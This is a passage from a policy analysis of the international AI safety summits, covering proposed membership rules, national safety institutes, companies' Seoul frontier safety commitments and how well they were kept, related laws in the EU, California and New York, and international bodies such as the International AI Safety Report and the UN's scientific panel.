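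Only core members could bid to host, too. They would vote on the bids two years in advance, and hosting would rotate between regions. Under these rules Switzerland, which is not among the sixteen, could not have bid for the 2027 summit. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues because they make it easier for the major AI powers to attend. The memo names Africa as an example of a region in the rotation, but Africa would have no eligible candidate.

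Velasco and colleagues propose reviewing the criteria periodically and accept that the membership may need to change as new countries become important, but they give no timetable, application process or voting rule. Criteria based on capability might also encourage countries to build more powerful models to earn a seat, whereas rewarding regulation and testing would encourage work that the core group presumably wants more of.

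The strongest reason to accept these faults is that the core includes both the United States and China, which makes it much closer to the agreement between A and B in the worked example than to the club. Including both also brings Underdal's problem into the core, because sixteen members that must agree on one text will get only what the most reluctant of them accepts. The memo would work better if core members could take on different obligations, as Gilligan suggests. For example, all sixteen could agree to report serious incidents, while only those with frontier developers would have to test models before release.

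### The summits as twin tracks

Belfield, who also co-wrote the memo, thought in September 2024 that the larger of the summits' two existing tracks, which included China, helped governments reach a common understanding of AI, while the American allies in the smaller track made more detailed agreements. That fits the first two summits reasonably well, although the Seoul ministers' text was more specific than the leaders' text.

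This arrangement has a very different inner group from the memo's. It leaves out China, so in the example it resembles an agreement among A, C, D and E. Under a common rule of 2, they would score 1.1, a little over half of what all five states achieve. The smaller track could do better only if its members trusted one another enough to go beyond the common rule, or if leaving China out let them discuss subjects that nobody would raise in front of it.

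Britain chose the eleven members of the smaller track in 2023. They stayed the same at Seoul and published no conditions for other governments to join. The outer group at least had its own texts. Guests can't count on that when a host creates a crude second tier by limiting them to certain days.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul leaders' agreement, was slightly more open. By early 2025, according to Velasco and colleagues, its members were nine countries and the EU's AI Office. All the countries except Kenya had attended the Seoul leaders' session. Countries may find it easier to join an inner group through technical work than through a leaders' meeting, because they can contribute staff and research without the usual argument about rank. China was not a member, and the memo warns that relying heavily on the network could discourage China and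 others from taking part in summits.

### Admission in stages

Staged admission gives states a better way to move inward, because the founders plan for newcomers from the beginning. To join Europe's monetary union, for example, governments had to bring their deficits and inflation under control, so a country that was not ready knew what it had to change.

The disadvantage is the wait for new members. Suppose that C, D and E in the worked example keep their rule of 5 until B is willing to accept it. The weighted score is 0.5 until B joins and 2.75 afterwards, compared with 2.0 if all five adopted a common rule. Over ten years, the club's average score would exceed 2.0 only if B joined within about three years and four months. The club could admit B at once by lowering its rule to 3, but then it would score 1.65.

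Starting with the most willing states is much riskier for AI than for trade, because several generations of AI models can appear in three years. It makes sense if the founders have something the larger states want, or if the larger states would refuse any agreement now. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* gives some support for this approach. In its model, a coalition can start small and become large over time, and narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones.

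Belfield's plan uses access to computer chips as an incentive to join. He proposes an international AI agency that would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Under a further agreement, only countries with certified rules on frontier AI could import the most advanced chips.

The offer is least attractive to the two states that matter most, the United States and China. The United States hardly needs permission to import chips that American companies design. China would benefit from easier access, but it would have to open its AI industry to outside monitoring, and it has been developing its own chips to reduce its dependence on foreign ones. The plan therefore has more influence over middle powers than over either country, unless the United States uses its position in the chip supply chain to bring China in.

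Belfield would also introduce the obligations gradually. Monitors would start by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised, then try remote checks on computing use, and only later inspect data centres. He takes the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency now carries out much more intrusive inspections and, by his count, has 178 member states.

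The nuclear precedent suggests that an organisation can admit many states early and become stricter later, the opposite of what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons, while other members gave up the right to acquire any and accepted inspections to verify this. An AI agreement that followed this pattern might exempt the countries it most needed to cover.

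Summit hosts could adopt one part of staged admission without a new agency or a treaty. A host planning a closed session on testing could publish the conditions for entry, such as a public body able to test advanced models and a law that protects confidential results. Kenya or Brazil could then work towards meeting them. The host might still refuse China on security grounds even if it met the conditions, but would have to say so openly.

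## Effects on national policy and on companies

*From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) credits the Bletchley Park summit with producing safety institutes and the Seoul summit with producing voluntary commitments from companies. Both appeared around the time of those summits, but governments tend to save announcements for big international events, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the summits caused them.

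### When a summit deserves credit

Four questions help to judge whether a summit changed what a government or company did. Had it planned the measure before the summit was scheduled? Did it announce the measure there? Did money, legislation or some other action follow? And did the measure survive a change of government? If the plan already existed, the summit may have affected only its timing. Survival is weaker evidence of the cause, but an effect that disappears at the next election matters little.

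| Measure | Plans before the summit | Announcement there | Action afterwards | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British safety institute | A taskforce with £100 million | Yes, after a speech the week before | Yes | Kept, with a new name and narrower mission |
| American safety institute | Testing duties in an executive order | Yes | Yes, with much less money | Kept, with a new name and different mission |
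| Bletchley testing plan | Companies had promised outside testing, but not by governments | Yes | Some companies gave access | Continued for at least one company |
| British frontier AI bill | None | No | No bill by September 2026 | The new government promised it |
| Company safety frameworks | Three companies had one before Seoul | Yes, in Seoul | Nine more by December 2025 | Companies have rewritten some of them |

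### The safety institutes

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million in spring 2023, before he announced any summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the taskforce was first meant to give Britain AI capabilities of its own and to encourage people to adopt safe models. The government turned it towards safety around the time it announced the summit, and put Ian Hogarth in charge, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a reckless race to build more general AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November.

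So the Bletchley Park summit didn't cause the funding, and it is doubtful that it caused the change of purpose, because the summit and the new purpose probably had a common cause. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, talked to him about extreme risks and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. After that conversation, he might have built a testing body even without a summit.

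Labour kept the institute after defeating Sunak in the 2024 election. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. After the Bletchley Park summit, a minister had told the UK Parliament that the institute would work on all the risks, including bias and misinformation, so Labour dropped part of the original mission. The institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

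The summit is more likely to have prompted the creation of the American institute. Two days before the Bletchley Park summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of models more advanced than any yet built to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on the summit's first day. The order had already given American officials a good deal of testing work, which somebody would have had to do anyway. But the decision to create a named institute came less than a week after Sunak had announced his, and it looks like an attempt to match him. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, far less than the British institute had.

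Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but did not close the AI Safety Institute. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies. It also assesses foreign models and is supposed to protect American firms from burdensome rules abroad, a task that was not discussed at the Bletchley Park summit.

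Other countries followed quickly enough to suggest imitation. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and Canada budgeted for one that April. The next three summit hosts all founded institutes too. South Korea's president promised one at his own summit and opened it in November 2024, France created its present institute ten days before the Paris summit, and India announced one the same week as France. A government about to host an AI summit evidently wants an institute to show attendees. This is an effect of the summits, but a new institute may have little money or staff, and the French one mainly coordinates bodies that already existed.

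### The testing plan after Bletchley Park

The plan that came out of Sunak's closed session is stronger evidence that summits change policy. Leading companies had told the White House in July 2023 that they would let outsiders test their models for dangers, but the plan for governments to do some of that testing before release was largely new.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute access to models before release, nearly six months after agreeing to do so. The British technology department did not say whether it considered voluntary promises enough.

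Access improved later that year. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the two institutes then jointly tested new models from both companies before release. They did the same with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after both countries had changed government. Google, however, gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025. The plan covered testing both before and after release, so Google did about half of what it had agreed to.

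The Bletchley Park summit probably contributed more to this than to the creation of the institutes. Britain needed the companies' consent and got a public promise from their chief executives in front of eleven governments, but it had no way to enforce that promise.

### The British bill that did not appear

Sunak chose not to legislate. He told the Royal Society that Britain should not rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Kyle, then in opposition, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on the companies that build the most powerful models. In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules of this kind, but proposed none.

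Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea in vaguer terms. As technology secretary, Kyle was soon talking about humility towards companies that invest more than the British state does. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that ministers feared losing American investment. By February 2025, TIME reported, the government had delayed its plans in order to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

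The bill had still not appeared by September 2026. A government update on AI that month did not list a bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Britain did more than any other country to start the series and has the best-funded institute, yet it has no law that requires developers to hand over models for testing. This counts against the idea that hosting a summit changes the host's policy. The summit may have helped put the promise in Labour's manifesto, since Kyle first made the demand in response to the summit, but the promise has not led to a bill in Parliament.

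### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additional signatories in an update of 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

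*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full online by AGORA, required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and explain how it had chosen its thresholds for intolerable risk. An outsider should be able to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each company had to describe what it would do if one did. The promise not to develop or deploy a model at all applied only "in the extreme", when no precautions could keep its risks below the threshold.

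The companies kept some discretion. They would take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and could keep information private if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. They could also change their approach later if they said so publicly and gave reasons, a provision that became important in 2026.

Little of this was new. One paragraph, on outside testing, protection of unreleased models, labels for AI-generated content and public reports on what models can do, follows promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed those. The framework idea was also older. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,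 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that all three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment.

The Seoul summit added a deadline and a longer list of companies. Seven of the sixteen signatories had made no promises to the White House, including xAI, Mistral AI and all those from Asia and the Gulf.

### How well companies complied

By September 2024 only one more company, a small start-up called Magic, had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Magic was not among the original sixteen. Then, in early February 2025, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs within about a week, and xAI produced a draft. The timing is hard to explain except by the Paris deadline.

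Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group did not explain in its announcement how it turned the documents into grades, so the grades are best read as one critic's opinion. The count of ten is more useful, and it includes Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

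Counting only published documents gives a more favourable result. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the pledge. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, so no Chinese company had carried out the pledge.

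The most careful study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), looked at what the twelve frameworks contain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every company on each. They worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped to develop the benchmark they used.

| | Score |
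|---|---|
| Highest company (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median company | 18% |
| Lowest company (Cohere) | 8% |
| Imaginary company with the best score on every criterion | 51% |

As the last row shows, a company that copied the strongest practices of its competitors would score almost three times the median, so the low scores can't all be due to immature science. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together reached 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. Governance covers ordinary management arrangements, such as internal audit and who has the final say, that banks and airlines have had for decades.

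Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, although the companies had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most also avoided committing themselves on important decisions, such as a pause, by using phrases like "may consider". Some measured their risks against those of their competitors, which could let the whole industry relax its standards together.

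Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. Their benchmark is also much stricter than the Seoul promises, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company kept 18 per cent of those promises.

For comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on their earlier promises to the US government. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. All six members scored higher than any non-member. They are big companies with large safety teams, which may fully explain the gap. But the forum also publishes technical guidance on carrying out such commitments, including the frameworks promised in Seoul, and the summit series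 has nobody to do this between meetings.

### Google's late safety report

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. TIME covered the letter, as did Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

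Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a report on its safety tests. It published an eight-page document with only a short section on safety 22 days later, and added 17 pages of detailed results on 28 April. The results showed significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them, which the parliamentarians also objected to.

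Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that its models were rigorously checked by the British institute and others. It then told TIME that the institute had received this model only after release. Earlier, a Google manager had explained the missing report by calling the release experimental. But Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, so the letter's request for a more sensible definition of deployment was reasonable.

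The wording of the Seoul pledge gives Google a better defence, because the companies agreed to report publicly on their models but set no date for reports on individual releases. Fortune (2025) instead cited the White House commitments, which make the complaint stronger because Google had promised a report for every major public release that advanced the state of the art. The complaint about outside testing is also fairly strong, because mentioning unnamed testers does little to meet the Seoul promise to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing the models.

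OpenAI also published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late by the same standard, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, said he had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi Declaration came out, Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Most people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary.

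Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now separately lists what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, but it does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

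Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an older exception that had attracted less attention. Starting with the second version of the policy, dated October 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections of its own. The Seoul text contains no such exception, so Anthropic had qualified its promise within five months of making it.

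It is debatable whether Anthropic broke the Seoul pledge. It has dropped the promise it made there to hold back a model whose risks it cannot control. But signatories could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. A company can apparently follow the agreed procedure and still abandon the most important commitment, which is a serious fault in the pledge.

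Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

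That argument reflects badly on the summits, which were supposed to help governments and companies act together. One of the most safety-minded companies in the series gave up a promise because it did not think the others would act. Anthropic (2026) also complained that governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness. By July the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the document's changelog.

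### From voluntary promises to law

Three laws now require something like the Seoul frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and these developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. California passed SB 53 that September. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027.

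The first two resemble the Seoul promises closely in places.

| Promise in Seoul | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give one to the EU's AI Office | Publish one |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define levels of risk and when they are acceptable | Describe how the company sets and checks thresholds |
| Hold back a model if its risks are too high | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | No duty to hold a model back |
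| Explain the role of outsiders in assessing risk | Use independent evaluators in many cases | Report how far outside evaluators took part |

The resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, though, and all three had separate origins. EU negotiators had agreed the duties for systemic-risk models before the Seoul summit. California's legislators had been working since February 2024 on an earlier bill to require safety protocols, which the governor vetoed that September.

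The evidence of a direct link is strongest for the EU code. Velasco and colleagues say it built on the summit commitments, and they were in a position to know, because two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were among the experts who led the drafting. But they wrote this while the code was still a draft, and did not say which passages came from Seoul. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to take account of international approaches when it organises such codes. This gave the drafters a reason to consult the Seoul text, but they also had to consider several others.

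The documented source of California's SB 53 is company practice. The legislature found in the bill that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public. Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic says its own 2023 policy encouraged competitors' frameworks and informed the laws, and does not mention Seoul in that account. Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer this version, but the dates support it for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

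When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she said it built on California's framework. Any influence the Seoul summit had on the New York law was therefore indirect, through California's.

The Seoul summit's most likely contribution to the laws was indirect. Safety frameworks, which could look like an experiment when three companies had them, looked like normal practice once a dozen did. Legislators find it easier to require what most of an industry already does, so the summit would have helped even if nobody drafting the laws consulted its text.

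The laws also address some weaknesses of the pledges. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, which would have settled the argument about Gemini. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, although it's unclear what counts as a breach. But the threat of fines also gives companies a good reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so it can rewrite its voluntary policy without affecting them.

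### Company pledges in New Delhi

The companies promised much less at the 2026 summit. They made two voluntary pledges under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to improve understanding of how people use AI, with anonymised and aggregated data, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* adds that this evidence is meant to support policymaking. The second pledge was to make AI work better across languages and cultures.

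TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The two pledges suit an Indian summit because a model that works well in English may give poor answers in Tamil or Marathi, and the Indian government wants to know how AI is affecting work. Neither pledge concerns severe risks, although Fortune (2026) called them "safety commitments".

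It is not clear how far the companies have acted on these commitments. For the first, another report on how people use AI models would be weak evidence that the summit had changed anything, because Anthropic had published such data regularly since February 2025 and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. A company's first release of data on use in India would be much stronger evidence.

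*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, criticises the Delhi summit for creating no means of enforcement. The Seoul summit had none either, but it did have a due date and a document that anyone could look for, so critics were able to grade the companies within days.

### Do summits only set dates?

A sceptic could explain most of this record without giving the summits much credit. Britain had funded its taskforce before it planned a summit, and the leading companies had written frameworks with thresholds before they went to Seoul. European and Californian lawmakers were already working on legislation. On this view, governments and companies had made the important decisions anyway, and the summits affected only the timing of the announcements.

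Velasco and colleagues reply that the regular dates were essential for turning early discussions into firm commitments. They also say that attention from heads of government strengthened companies' safety teams and encouraged executives to give safety a higher priority. They offer no measurements, and executives' priorities are hard to observe from outside.

The frameworks published in February 2025 are better evidence that the summits influenced companies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all published safety policies at Britain's request before the Bletchley Park summit, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* and the later statement to Parliament. But none of the three produced a full framework until shortly before the Paris deadline. They might have written one eventually, perhaps when the EU code required it, but the summit seems to have brought it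 forward by several months. All twelve companies on METR's list had also signed the pledge, though that may be partly because companies that intended to write a framework were more willing to sign. Magic, for example, signed after publishing its own.

Anthropic wrote the first framework without a summit deadline and got the highest score from Stelling and colleagues, while Cohere wrote one to meet the deadline and got the lowest. Two companies are too few to prove that rushing lowers quality, but a deadline clearly doesn't guarantee a good framework.

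Deadlines also failed when no one in particular was responsible for meeting them. The Seoul ministers' deadline for risk thresholds passed without an agreed text. Each company, however, had to produce a specific document, and failing to do so embarrassed that company. California now requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so a regulator has taken over the summit's most useful role for those companies.

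## Effects on international institutions

A regular scientific report on AI safety and a network of government testing institutes both grew out of the first two summits, and neither depends on the next summit's host to continue. Since 2025, the United Nations, China and the United States have built other channels, but the summits contributed little to most of them.

| Body | How it began | Link to the summits | United States | China |
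|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Agreement at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Direct | Did not back the 2026 edition | Backs it |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Meeting in San Francisco, November 2024 | Direct, through the Seoul leaders' text | Member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Partial | Voted against the panel's membership | Supports both |
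| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | None | Not a member | Founder |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Talks between the two governments, September 2026 | None documented | Party | Party |

### The International AI Safety Report

According to the UK Government, the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. This committed them to very little, since Britain supplied the secretariat and Yoshua Bengio led the writing.

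Bengio and his writers decide what goes into the International AI Safety Report, though a panel of nominees from about 30 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts. By contrast, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which takes days of negotiation and makes it awkward for them to disown the result. Because governments don't approve the AI report, they can't weaken its findings, but they can ignore it more easily.

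The summits set the publication schedule of the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The first full report came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025 because AI was changing too fast for an annual report.

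The International AI Safety Report had little visible influence on the declarations that followed it, though delegates may well have read it. The January 2025 edition covered biological weapons and loss of control, but the Paris statement, issued less than two weeks later, mentioned neither. The second full report appeared less than three weeks before the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

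The evidence that the report was used is better in California. In 2025 a group of experts convened by the governor cited it in their advice on frontier AI policy, and the legislature mentioned that advice in SB 53. One of the group's three leaders, Tino Cuéllar, had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park. The group cited many other sources too, so the law might have looked much the same without the report. Still, this is a documented link between a summit and a law, and it didn't involve a declaration.

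The report, the summits' main scientific product, has also lost the support of the country with the most frontier developers. TIME reported that the American government declined to back the February 2026 edition, although it had backed the one before. Britain and the EU still supported it, as did China, the rival that caused the most concern at the summits.

### The network of safety institutes

Leaders at the Seoul summit called a network of safety institutes a "shared ambition". Six months later, in November 2024, officials launched the network in San Francisco. Its members were nine countries and the EU, and the United States was the first chair. The network formed quickly for an international body, probably because it needed no treaty and most members already had an institute.

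Its members have run at least three joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models to see whether different institutes would get comparable results. The second examined safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The third, in 2025, examined whether *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, leaked private data, assisted fraud or could conduct cyberattacks.

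In these exercises, the institutes were testing their own methods as much as the models. This work is slow, but it is necessary if countries are to trust each other's results. None of the exercises was meant to decide whether a company should release a model.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name fairly describes the joint tests, but it also suggests a more limited purpose, since governments can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing to do anything about it. The change presumably made membership more comfortable for the Trump administration, which had stayed in the network.

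China has its own network of research bodies and remains outside this one. The institutes can still test many Chinese models, because Chinese companies often release them for anyone to download. But the institutes can't examine those models before release, and Chinese developers have little reason to adopt test methods they had no part in designing.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

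The summits at most added support for the UN's plan to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, which came partly from the UN's own work. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his advisory body on AI in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Park summit, and the body recommended both the panel and the dialogue in 2024. UN members accepted the two ideas in the Global Digital Compact that September. Signatories at the Paris summit repeated their support for the dialogue in February 2025, and the General Assembly settled the terms in August.

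Governments nominate panel members for the International AI Safety Report, but not for the UN panel. The UN held an open call and chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire. Guterres proposed the names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation said the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. No more than two members may share a nationality, and all serve in a personal capacity.

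Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. His presence is the clearest link between the summits and the UN's work, and the two groups seem to hold similar views. In the summer of 2026, the panel warned that governments might get proof of a danger only after it was too late to prevent it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The 2025 International AI Safety Report had made nearly the same point, which it called the "evidence dilemma".

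The panel's members took three months to produce their first report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and the report covers the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as the risks. The panel's advice must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, and military AI is outside its remit.

Governments probably do not need two international reports on AI with the same chair. The older one has more experience behind it and can concentrate on severe risks, while the UN's has a mandate from the General Assembly and can reach countries that no summit host invited in 2023. If money became short and a government chose to fund only one, it could justify the UN's more easily to most of the world. But given the American vote, replacing the older report with the UN's would not bring the United States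 back.

The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, has very little power to make decisions. In a press release, the UN promised every government "an equal seat" and said developing countries would shape the outcomes. But the main outcome of the first meeting is a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency. There the co-chairs are supposed to look for "common understandings" among governments, which will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact.

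In consultations before the Geneva meeting, the UN received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many governments, not just the French and Indian hosts, wanted the summits to move towards access and development. It also makes the Dialogue an unpromising place to agree on limits for frontier models.

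Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported her saying that smaller groups of countries could act without waiting for a global framework. Her view is close to the argument for a small group of governments, which a General Assembly president might have been expected to reject.

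Like the Paris and New Delhi summits, the Dialogue therefore brings many governments together to discuss AI in general, and it could replace that part of the series without much loss. It does not replace the closed session on testing at Bletchley Park or the company promises at Seoul. The UN may be starting to seek promises from companies too, since Guterres asked for an AI Child Safety Pledge in July, but on a much narrower subject.

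### Why Geneva will host two AI meetings together

The first Dialogue took place alongside AI for Good, the annual event run by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Switzerland will hold its summit alongside AI for Good in June 2027.

The reasons are probably practical. AI for Good already uses Palexpo, the same exhibition centre, and brings officials, companies and exhibitors to the city. The event could also supply some of the side events that Switzerland's budget does not cover. Ministers from poorer countries could attend both meetings for the price of one flight. The arrangement also serves the Swiss government's aim of strengthening Geneva as a home for international organisations. Albert Rösti attended the Dialogue and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, including companies and civil society, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder'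 process in AI governance* (2026).

The UN's main political meeting on AI, the Dialogue, will be in New York in May, a month before the Swiss-hosted summit. Governments may well make the same speeches at both unless the Swiss give ministers something more specific to discuss.

Holding the summit beside AI for Good could also give industry more influence over it. In July, ITU launched a commission there with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and build trust, not to regulate. Stokel-Walker reported an open letter objecting that the commission had no members from civil society or universities. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now thought the Dialogue that week had raised the alarm about humanitarian risks, while AI for Good had mostly listened to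 companies.

### China's initiative and its new organisation

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is a statement of principles, with no members or staff. It calls for equal rights to develop AI and a central role for the UN. China then pursued the same themes at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building in July 2024 with American support. A few months earlier, China had supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

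A year later Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. China launched it in July 2026 and plans to base it in that city. The organisation is much better suited to capacity-building than to safety rules, because China can offer training, open models and equipment to countries that want them. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Dialogue in July that countries in the global South lacked the means to assess and audit AI, and that China was helping them through the UN.

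China does not present its organisation as a rival to the UN. In late September a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether talks between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI. He replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's account of his answer does not mention the AI summits, which suggests that China may not regard them as important, though a single press briefing is weak evidence.

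### The US-China channel

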